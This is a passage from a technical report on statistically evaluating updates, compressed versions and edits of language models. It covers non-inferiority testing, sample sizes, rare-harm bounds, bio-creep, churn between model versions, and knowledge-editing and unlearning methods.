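(share of urgent)² × (variance among urgent) / 500 + (share of others)² × (variance among others) / 500.

Among urgent cases, 80 in 500 add 20 to the cost and 30 in 500 subtract 20. The average change is +2.0 and the variance is 110 × 400 / 500 − 2.0² = 84. Among the others, the average change is −50 / 9,500 = −0.0053 and the variance is 350 / 9,500 − 0.0053² = 0.0368. Then:

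- the weighted average is 0.05 × 2.0 − 0.95 × 0.0053 = 0.095;
- its variance is 0.0025 × 84 / 500 + 0.9025 × 0.0368 / 500 = 0.000486;
- the standard error is 0.022, and the 95% interval is 0.052 to 0.138.

These 1,000 cases, split evenly between urgent and ordinary, are almost as informative as 10,000 random ones. The most precise design would sample each group in proportion to its share multiplied by its standard deviation, but that requires knowing the flip rates in advance. Here it would mean about 715 urgent and 285 ordinary cases, and would narrow the interval only to 0.055–0.135.

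Oversampling saves model runs and grading time, but someone still has to find the urgent cases. If 5% of cases are urgent, finding 500 means sorting through about 10,000. Teams that write urgent cases themselves avoid this work, but their cases may be easier or harder than real ones.

### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

A team that had run only the 1,000 random cases could truthfully report no significant increase in cost. But the interval would also include an increase of 0.225 per case, which would nearly double the old version's cost of 0.24.

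*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains, with a hypothetical smaller study, why a non-significant difference doesn't show that two treatments are equivalent. Having fewer participants makes a non-significant result more likely but doesn't make the treatments more alike. A developer who releases any update that shows no statistically significant harm can therefore pass more updates by testing each on fewer cases.

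*PresenceBench* (2026) tested language models with and without a policy for adapting to the user's state. Human raters found breaches of a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 replies with the policy and 1 of 72 without it. The difference of 6.9 percentage points wasn't statistically significant (95% interval from −0.6 to +15.7 points), and the paper rightly claims neither that the policy is harmful nor that it is safe. A release rule that blocked only statistically significant increases in breaches would have allowed the policy.

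Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculated how often two rules would release a harmful update. In their example, the update lowers a score by 0.20, the developer can tolerate a loss of only 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks the update only when the data show that the loss exceeds the tolerance would release it 56% of the time. A rule that releases the update only when the data show that the loss is within the tolerance would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

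### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

The second rule is a *non-inferiority test*. It starts from the assumption that the update is worse by at least a declared *margin*, and the data have to overturn that assumption. For a change in cost, the update passes if

average change + 1.645 × standard error < margin.

The factor 1.645 limits the chance of passing an unacceptable update to 5%. Less data makes the left-hand side larger, so a small test now makes the update less likely to pass.

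Suppose the triage team declares a margin of 0.02 per case, or 10 extra missed cases per 10,000. The update's upper limit is 0.095 + 1.645 × 0.021 = 0.130, which is above the margin, so the update fails. The lower end of its interval, 0.054, is also above the margin, so the data show that the update is unacceptable. The update would also fail on the 1,000 random cases, but for lack of evidence, because that interval extends from below zero to well above the margin.

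The same update passes a non-inferiority test on accuracy. Its accuracy loss is zero with a standard error of 0.21 points, so the upper limit is 0.35 points, within the half-point margin. A non-inferiority test is the right kind of test, but it doesn't help if the team applies it to the headline metric.

An *equivalence test* checks that changes in either direction stay within a limit. It suits a compressed model that a company sells as interchangeable with the original, because even an improvement could break programs built around the old answers. For costly errors, only an increase matters, so a non-inferiority test is enough. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* notes that medical researchers use both tests when they expect little or no difference, such as when a simpler operation replaces a standard one. Developers who expect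 an update to improve the average can still require proof that it does not worsen a particular kind of error.

Whether an update passes then depends on the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends setting it before seeing the data, at the smallest difference that matters in practice, and making it smaller where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. On 10,000 triage cases, a margin of 2 accuracy points allows 200 extra errors. If all 200 were missed urgent cases, they would cost 4,000, more than all the old version's errors combined.

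### How many cases a test needs

Singh gives a formula for planning a paired test:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √churn / margin)².

The number of test cases needed is ((1.645 + 0.842) × √churn / margin)². The 1.645 limits the chance of passing an unacceptable update to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a harmless update an 80% chance of passing. Median churn was 12% across 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. With that churn and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives (2.487 × √0.12 / 0.02)², or about 1,855 cases.

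| Benchmark | Median churn | Cases needed | Cases needed if unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 7,617 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 7,233 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 2,671 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 7,727 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,722 |

The number of cases needed depends on how often the two versions disagree, and only a little on difficulty. GPQA is harder than MMLU for these models but needs about a third as many cases. Pairing reduces the overall requirement by a factor of 4.2, about twice the reduction that Kotawala found. The variance formula predicts this difference, since a compressed model disagrees with its original less often than two unrelated models do.

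Singh's formula gives 1,855 cases for a one-sided non-inferiority test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a model whose accuracy hasn't changed. Singh describes this as enough for an equivalence test, but that test checks two limits and would pass such a model only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 2,570 cases. The table can be used as it stands for checking that an update is no worse.

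Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of cases needed, to 7,420. All these figures assume that the update causes no loss. If it actually loses 1 point and the margin is 2 points, the true loss is only 1 point below the margin, so the test again needs about 7,420 cases.

The formula also works for costs, with the standard deviation of the cost change in place of √churn. For example, a harmless triage update might have as many flips as before but in equal numbers each way: 55 urgent cases newly missed and 55 newly caught, with 175 false alarms added and 175 removed. Showing that this update raises the average cost by less than 0.02 per case would take about 68,500 random cases, or about 7,800 if half of them are urgent. This is harder than detecting the harmful update, because that update's effect was almost five times the margin. A team with only 1,000 cases will have to accept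 a wider margin or keep the old version.

Kübler and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of testing by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip between right and wrong. They ran a model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and 5,604 never flipped. The remaining questions contained 86% of the flips caused by one compressed version of the model and 89% of those caused by another. Dropping the stable questions is a good way to test for a general decline, but it is riskier when a single flip can have serious consequences, because 11% to 14% of the flips were on the dropped questions.

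### Varying answers and related cases

Test results vary with the choice of questions, and also because language models often answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the varying answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions when comparing a pair of models. Running each question several times and averaging the results can therefore make a test considerably more sensitive.

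*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured refusals by running each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B and taking the most common result as the model's true behaviour. A single run agreed with that result 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs agreed 95%. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt, and more before high-stakes decisions.

Scoring each case by the majority of its runs can hide harm. A model that fulfils a dangerous request in 6 of 20 runs counts as refusing it, even though someone who keeps asking will soon succeed. Recording the average cost over all runs is safer for costly errors. The unit of analysis is still the case, because running 1,000 cases five times each doesn't produce 5,000 independent cases.

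Cases can also be related. A model may fail ten questions about the same patient or from the same document for one reason, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions. Kotawala examined the nine score gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of a leaderboard based on 12,032 questions. Four were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. Treating questions on the same subject as related raised the number to six. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides a paired non-inferiority test for data with related cases.

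Both versions must also be scored the same way. Singh found that a model's score on GSM8K went from 23% to 57% when different software extracted the final answers from the same text. If a release changes both the model and the scoring software, nobody can tell which caused a difference in scores.

### Very rare harms

For the gravest errors, the most common test result is none at all. If a harm occurs with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately

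p = 3 / n.

A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the safety benchmark AdvBench, is therefore still consistent with a harm rate as high as 0.57%. For a clean run of 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%, which would mean 1,400 harmful replies a day at a million conversations a day. Researchers in drug safety have long used the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If the 520 prompts cover ten kinds of harm equally, a clean result is consistent with a rate as high as 5.6% for each kind.

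Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harm. A test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding no harm if the harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts, and a 77% chance if it occurs half as often, so such a result hardly helps a developer tell the two rates apart. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts without harm are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying the model below 5%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but far too small for very rare ones.

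Using better attacks can sometimes replace testing more prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, an attack works on 90% of attempts against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. One failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-a-thousand example. An attack that works 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% against safe ones is nearly useless for telling the two apart, despite its high success rate.

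Small counts also make it hard to compare versions. The third triage candidate in the previous section had 4 fatal misses per 10,000 cases, and the old version had 2. Even if the two versions missed entirely different cases, a split of 4 to 2 or worse for the candidate would occur in 34% of tests if the versions were equally safe. If a new version fixes none of the old version's fatal misses, it must add at least five for the one-sided exact McNemar test to give a p-value below 0.05.

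That doesn't show the candidate is safe either. Four observed deaths are compatible with a true rate of about 9 per 10,000. To show that an update stays within a ceiling of 2 per 10,000, the team would need about 15,000 random cases with no fatal miss. Only urgent cases can end in a fatal miss, so 750 urgent cases without one would provide the same evidence. But a version exactly at the ceiling would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a fair chance, a version must be well below the ceiling or be tested on many more cases.

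### Testing many slices at once

If a team tests 20 independent slices for harm and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an update that changes nothing has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

This correction makes a release rule that blocks only detected harm more likely to let a bad update through, because blocking the update then requires stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that lowered the score on one slice by 2.2 points, with a tolerance of 2 points and 512 cases in each slice.

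| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slice shows significant harm, with correction | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Every slice passes a non-inferiority test, without correction | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The figures are the share of trials in which each rule released the bad update. This particular update exceeded the tolerance for harm by only 0.2 points, so releasing it would do little damage. The more important result is that the first rule released it more often as the number of slices grew, while the second did not.

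The second rule needs no correction for multiple tests. An update that is unacceptable on some slice has to pass the test on that slice to be accepted, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. Adding more tests cannot raise its chance of passing overall.

Requiring an update to pass on every protected slice also blocks some harmless updates. If a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing on each slice, and the slices are independent, it has a 73% chance of passing on all of them with three slices but only 12% with 20. A team therefore does better to protect a few slices where errors are costly and to test enough cases in each. It should write down the slices, their margins and the number of cases before the test. Otherwise it could drop a slice after the update fails on it.

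Testing even one protected slice can require many cases. The triage update reduced the share of urgent cases caught by 10 points, with a 90% interval of 6.6 to 13.4, so it would fail at any sensible margin. But with 500 urgent cases and the same churn of 22%, the test could reliably pass a harmless update only at a margin of about 5 points. A margin of 2 points would require about 3,400 urgent cases.

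Zhang and colleagues met this problem when they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They treated each digit as a slice, with a tolerance of 3 points and only 35 to 37 test cases per digit. Their procedure kept the old version in all five runs, even when an update improved average accuracy, because the statistical bound they used had a margin of error of about 41 points at that sample size. A less cautious method could not have shown that errors stayed within the tolerance either, since 36 cases without a new error are still consistent with a true rate of 8%.

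Slices outside the protected list are also worth checking. Kübler and colleagues compared ways of combining tests across several tasks to detect harm. Pooling all the flips worked best when a loss was spread across tasks, and testing the single largest drop worked best when only one task got worse. A suspicious result in an unlisted slice is a reason to collect new cases there and test again.

When a team tries many versions of an update on the same test, a bad one can pass by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a bad release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A team can also choose its candidate on separate development data and use the final test once. If that candidate fails, the team needs fresh test cases or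 a method designed for repeated testing before it tries again. Kotawala found that a method that stays valid however often someone checks the results roughly doubled the threshold for a conclusion.

### Successive updates and bio-creep

Each update can pass a sound non-inferiority test while the model slowly gets worse. The test's margin allows a small loss, and if every version is compared only with the one before it, the losses add up. Ten triage updates that each lose the full margin of 0.02 would raise the cost from 0.24 to 0.44. Drug researchers call it *bio-creep* when a new drug slightly worse than the standard becomes the standard for the next trial.

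Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem in simulations of a medical classifier. Its quality has two parts: *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. They call an update acceptable if

- neither measure falls by more than its margin, and
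- at least one measure improves.

The margin was 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. The definition therefore allows a model to lose 4 points of sensitivity for a tiny gain in specificity, which would raise the total cost where misses are expensive. The definition permits a different margin for each measure, so the developer can set a tighter one for the costlier error.

The simulations compared six policies. In the first simulation shown below, a developer proposed models that were each 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each step was acceptable, but every two steps lowered both measures. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten-round declines and recoveries. The table shows the average final sensitivity and specificity over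 50 repetitions.

| Policy | Rule for approving an update | Steady decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never approve | 78.8% / 78.7% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Blind | Always approve | Falls to chance level | 71.1% / 71.2% |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the current version | 71.5% / 71.9% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the first version | 77.9% / 77.8% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
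| BAC | Acceptable compared with every approved version, with a limit on expected bad approvals | 77.8% / 78.1% | 79.9% / 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements earn more room for approvals | 77.7% / 78.2% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

A team that tests each release against the last one would naturally use Reset. In the simulation of steady decline, Reset approved about nine updates, and performance fell by roughly 7 points on both measures. Baseline avoided that loss but did badly in the second simulation because, after the model had improved, it allowed later versions to fall back towards the quality of the first. Only BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

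Approval policies such as BABR treat the permitted error rate as a budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and use is counted over a moving window of 15 rounds, so a developer can't keep proposing updates until one passes by luck. BABR also adds to the budget when a new version proves better than the last benchmark version, which lets it approve good updates faster.

In another simulation, each proposal was 4 points better than the current model on both measures. Stricter policies improved more slowly, though all the policies that allowed updates finished at about 80%. Sensitivity averaged over the whole run was 79.0% for Blind, 77.1% for Reset, 75.7% for BABR and 75.3% for BAC, compared with 68.2% with no updates.

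The guarantees also assume that the better of two models stays better. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of models change over time, BAC averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. They suggest that an automatic policy handle routine updates while human experts do a full review every couple of years.

Zhang and colleagues propose two simpler safeguards for any series of releases. One is to compare every version with the same fixed reference, and the other is to limit the total loss from all the updates together. The Baseline results show the weakness of using a reference that never changes. A triage team could instead compare each update with the approved version that has had the lowest loss so far, scoring both on the same fresh set of urgent cases with the same error weights. Using fresh cases keeps a lucky score from becoming the standard.

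## Experiments on new versions and compressed models

Compression is a good test of how much an average score can hide, because developers want the compressed model to behave exactly like the original. The usual method, *quantization*, stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

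It is surprising that the flips cancelled out, because random changes should lower accuracy. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only a third of the time. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by how far the model's top answer leads the runner-up. For the largest Llama 2 model, the average lead was 76 percentage points when the answer was right and 43 when it was wrong, so small disturbances change wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of the model's wrong answers and only 5.0% of its right ones. Wrong answers that change also become right somewhat more than a third of the time.

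The damage was easier to see in longer replies. GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the same Llama 2 model's conversations 7.43 out of 10 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterwards. When asked to list only books published after 1980, a 4-bit version included some from 1954. The researchers picked such examples by hand. They describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not harm a given application.

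Later studies found the same pattern. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites work on model versions stored at 8 to 2 bits. In that work, moderately compressed versions diverged from the original even where accuracy looked unchanged. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that average accuracy cannot guarantee stable answers to individual questions.

### The public record on compression

Singh drew the 1,707 comparisons behind the sample-size formula from published test results. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The median churn was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. If the ratio of churn to accuracy change is calculated for each comparison, the median ratio is 3.85, excluding comparisons with no change in accuracy.

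| | Community versions of 2023 models | One vendor's versions of Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Shown to be equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Shown to differ | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The newer versions change the original's answers about a third as often as the older ones, but the ratio of churn to net change is 5.2 in both groups. Better compression has reduced hidden and visible changes in the same proportion. In most comparisons, the test was too small to show whether the versions were equivalent or different.

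In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two versions had identical accuracy. Some answers still flipped in 128 of these, and median churn across all 145 was 7.2%. The most extreme case was a compressed 7-billion-parameter model tested on 198 questions in one school subject. Compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, or 17.17% of the questions each way. An exact balance is more likely to occur by chance on a small test, and the model belongs to the noisier 2023 group, so its churn of 34% is not typical.

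The collection covers what developers have published and may not represent compression in general. It includes a 2023 model only if someone submitted both versions to a public leaderboard. The vendor tested its own releases.

### What claims of equivalence rest on

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. The search covered research papers on compression methods, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. It found 17 claims, 16 of which met the audit's criteria.

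None of the 16 declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result. None released the answers to individual questions for the tasks its claim covered, so outsiders could not count the flips.

The audit did not find that the claims were false. Eleven included enough detail to check whether their tests were large enough for a margin of 2 points, and ten of those tests were, by Singh's formula. The exception was the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ. It used 1,838 questions and the formula required 2,010, though 1,838 would have been enough if the assumed churn were slightly lower. The formula understates the size an equivalence test needs, so some of the other ten tests may also be too small.

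Choosing between compression methods requires a harder comparison, because two compressed versions can be closer in accuracy to each other than to the original. The compression methods GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh applied both to four models, repeated the process with five different text samples, and tested the results on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the sample changed which method scored higher.

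One of those combinations was a Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics. The AWQ version scored 0.58 points below the GPTQ version. Only the GPTQ version was right on 9.1% of the questions, and only the AWQ version was right on another 8.5%. A team choosing by average score would be relying on a difference that another text sample could reverse, even though the choice affects whether the model is right on more than a sixth of the questions.

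Singh recommends that developers declare a margin, run a paired test, report churn, state the sample size required and publish the individual answers. These steps do not measure how much harm the broken answers do, but users could use the published answers to weigh each error by the harm it would cause them.

### New versions and the Reliable Change Index

Most experiments on new versions use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The leading commercial models are much larger, and updates to them may introduce fewer errors or different ones.

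Jon-Paul Cacioli identified the reliable changes reported in *Beyond the Mean* with a tool from clinical psychology. Therapists use the *Reliable Change Index* to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For a test question, it is

RCI = (new share correct − old share correct) / S,

where S combines the measurement errors of the two versions:

S = √(E_old² + E_new²), with E = SD × √(1 − r).

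SD is the spread of a version's scores across questions, and r is the reliability of those scores, estimated from how well the scores from half the runs agree with those from the other half. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Cacioli asked each version 2,000 exam questions ten times, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. S was 0.085 for the Llama pair, so accuracy on a question had to change by more than 0.167, which means at least two answers in ten, to count as a reliable change.

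Each update improved three subjects and worsened one. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, with about 66 reliable improvements for every 100 reliable declines, and Qwen 3 got worse at law, with 80 for every 100. A law firm that upgraded because of Qwen 3's better average would have ended up with a worse model for legal questions.

Cacioli also used the Llama pair to compare repeated runs with the usual practice of testing each question once. The single test missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90.

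Some of the changes were predictable, because very low scores had little room to fall and very high scores had little room to rise. Among questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most twice in ten tries, all 163 reliable changes were improvements. Among those it answered correctly at least eight times in ten, all 105 were declines. The paper attributes part of this pattern to *regression toward the middle*, the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme when measured again. That would not explain why one family declined in physics and the other in law.

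The evidence for changes on individual questions is uneven. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, chance could produce up to 299 reliable declines for the Qwen pair, more than the 254 observed. The index also applies the same measurement error to every question, although answers vary most on questions that a model gets right about half the time. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering such a question correctly, their scores would differ by two or more answers in ten about half the time, enough to count as a reliable change.

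Larger changes are more convincing, and the median shift among reliably changed questions was nine answers in ten for Qwen and five in ten for Llama. The paper gives two conflicting totals for Llama's reliably changed questions, 426 and 591, and the 42% figure is based on the smaller one.

### Predicting which answers will break

If developers could tell which cases an update was likely to break, they could send those cases to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested this on five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using exam questions, mathematics and programming tasks. On one exam benchmark, the new versions failed 25% to 29% of the questions the old versions had answered correctly. The new Gemma version failed 25% even though its accuracy was 14 points higher.

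The simplest warning sign is low confidence in the new version's answer. Sheng and Lu calculated the chance that this sign ranks a broken answer as riskier than an unbroken one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On the same exam benchmark, the chance was 82% to 85% for questions the old version had answered correctly. In real use, nobody knows which questions those are. With all questions included, the chance fell to between 59% and 63%. One likely reason is that low confidence also flags questions that both versions get wrong.

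Other warning signs compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much more probability the new version assigns to its own answer than the old version does. These helped most often on programming and harder mathematics, but none worked best across all the updates. They also require access to the models' internal probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version. Sending back a random 10% would catch about 10% of the negative flips.

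| Update and task | Flips caught by comparing versions | Flips caught by low confidence | Change in accuracy when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming problems | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

The one clear gain was about three of 164 programming problems, and the researchers picked the warning signs after seeing the results. The method therefore has not been proven to raise accuracy.

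Sending cases back could still reduce the harm from errors, even if accuracy stays the same. In the Llama example, it repaired about eight broken programs and undid about eight improvements. That exchange would have been worthwhile if the repaired errors had been more harmful than the ones that returned. A triage team could test this by choosing which cases to send back according to the expected harm of an error. Sheng and Lu ranked cases only by the risk of a flip.

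### Errors by size, type and affected group

None of the studies described so far uses a cost matrix, so their flip rates show how much an update could rearrange errors but not whether the errors became more serious. Experiments that record the size of each error, its type or the group it affects provide more useful evidence of severity.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured the size of errors made by successive model versions, including recent commercial models. They had each version grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. With one prompt and one test set, the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash raised exact agreement from 52.9% to 54.1%, but the average error also grew, from 0.627 to 0.638 grades. Among the wrong grades alone, the average error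 rose from 1.33 to 1.39.

If each error is weighted by the number of grades it is off, the new Gemini version is more accurate but has a slightly higher weighted error. No significance test is reported for this difference, and with a simpler prompt the same update improved both measures. The prompt mattered even more when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini on another test set. Exact agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the simple prompt but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the more detailed one.

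The type of error in a computer program roughly indicates how much harm it will do. A syntax error stops the program from running, so the programmer notices at once, but wrong results may go unnoticed for months. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates code with the old and new models ten times per task and sorts the faults by type. The table shows the change in the number of faulty programs per 100, so a positive figure means the new model produced more of them.

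| Update | Benchmark | Fails its tests | Syntax error | Missing import or declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, further trained on the language Kotlin | HumanEval+ | −2.0 | +12.9 | +1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | −4.2 | +0.1 | +10.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | BigCodeBench | +12.2 | +2.6 | +51.6 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini | BigCodeBench | −11.4 | +0.3 | −28.3 |

The CodeLlama result shows that errors can also shift towards less troublesome kinds. Slightly fewer programs failed their tests, although many more had syntax errors. If every program with a syntax error also failed its tests, the number that ran but gave wrong results must have fallen by about 15 per 100. A team that looked only at syntax errors might reject an update that had reduced a more troublesome kind of error.

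The move to GPT-4o added many missing-import errors, in which a program uses a software library without loading it. Programmers can usually fix such an error with one line. GPT-4o mini wrote slower programs than GPT-4o for 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks, although slightly more of its programs passed their tests. Abbassi and colleagues report each type of fault separately and let users decide how much weight to give each one.

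An update can also reduce harm to one group of people while increasing it for another. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed each of ten small models in five ways and tested them for social bias. On one set of conversations, 21% of replies flipped between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score. Bias rose by as much as 18.6% against some groups and fell by as much as 14.1% against others, and these changes offset each other in the overall score.

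Compression changed 10% to 20% of the answers that the original model had been very uncertain about, and in most datasets fewer than 2% of the confident ones. Testers can therefore find many compression flips by starting with uncertain answers. Those flips may still be serious, since a triage model may be unsure about borderline urgent cases. The overall flip rates should also be treated with some caution, because Hua and colleagues used an automated classifier to label free-text replies and found it imprecise on two of the four free-text datasets.

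### Training updates to break fewer answers

Developers can also train the new version to keep the old version's correct answers. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) worked with models adapted to a particular task, and trained the updated model further on the task's examples. This training made the model more like the updated version without the extra training when it predicted the next word correctly, and more like the old model when it predicted wrongly.

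For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this method reduced negative flips on a language-understanding test from 10.3% to 6.1% of all questions, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. For one update to Microsoft's small Phi models, negative flips on the same test rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. For another, training towards a very weak old model lowered mathematics accuracy from 30% to 27%. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the method could pass on the old model's biases.

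Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) later made progress on image classifiers that must learn new categories. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, they add a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training and remove it afterwards. The model has to overcome the bonus to recognise the old categories, so it learns to separate them more clearly. To avoid reducing accuracy on the new categories, they also train the model to copy correct answers from both the old model and an ordinary new one.

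| | Ordinary update | Best earlier method | Ricci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative flips, CIFAR100 images | 14.0% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Negative flips, ImageNet images | 9.2% | 7.2% | 6.0% |

When the method reduced negative flips on ImageNet to 6.0%, the overall error rate rose from 32.9% to 34.1%. A variant reduced negative flips to 6.1% and left the overall error rate about the same, at 32.8%.

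Irankhah and Arif cite another method, which blends the old model's weights with the new model's. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes one that trains the new model under a cap on the number of negative flips. The paper's own method either keeps the existing answer or declines to answer, so any correct answer it loses becomes a refusal, which in many applications is less harmful than a wrong answer.

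These methods reduce the number of flips without giving more weight to the more harmful ones. Developers could instead cap the total harm from flips, or give more weight in training to cases where errors do more harm, but none of these experiments tested either approach.

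## Experiments on knowledge edits and unlearning

Developers use knowledge edits and unlearning to change a few of a model's answers and leave the rest alone. The usual tests check the answers that should change and a small sample of those that shouldn't, so serious errors in the other answers can go unnoticed.

### How a knowledge edit works

An edit changes a small part of the network, because retraining a whole model to correct one fact is expensive. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, explain the dominant approach with the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". The model completes it with "French", and the edit should make it answer "English". The editing method takes three steps:

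1. It finds the word and the layer of the network that most strongly determine the answer. The word is usually the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
2. It searches for a new layer output at that word that makes the model answer "English".
3. It changes the layer's weights so that the layer produces this output.

The method searches for a change Δ to the layer's weights W that brings (W + Δ)k close to m, where k is the layer's input at "Darrieux" and m is the new output. The change is also meant to keep the layer's output the same for a sample of other text.

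Researchers usually run three checks. They measure *edit success*, the share of edited facts for which the model gives the new answer. They also test the model with reworded questions, and they check *locality* by asking about unrelated facts that should have stayed the same.

High scores on these checks can be misleading because testers often give the model the earlier words of the correct answer and cut off its reply at that answer's length. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that more realistic scoring lowered the success rate on one set of questions from 95.5% to 58.5% for the editing method ROME, and from 92.9% to 55.2% for MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once.

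Liu and colleagues tested how edited models handle negation. In their example, a model edited to give Danielle Darrieux's mother language as English also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed in this way on all four datasets. Editing models with a sentence containing "is not English" also made them answer "English". A team that edits in a warning that a drug is not safe in pregnancy could therefore teach the model the opposite.

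### How unlearning works

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that the word "unlearning" covers. One is to remove the influence of particular training examples, such as when someone asks a company to delete their data. The ideal result is a model retrained without those examples. That model may still answer questions about them correctly, because other data taught it the same things. The other goal is to remove a whole concept or ability, such as knowledge that helps people make biological weapons, using only some examples of it.

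Retraining a large model costs too much, so most unlearning methods adjust the existing weights. They use a *forget set* of examples to remove and usually a *retain set* of examples to preserve. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so the model becomes less likely to produce the original text. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know".

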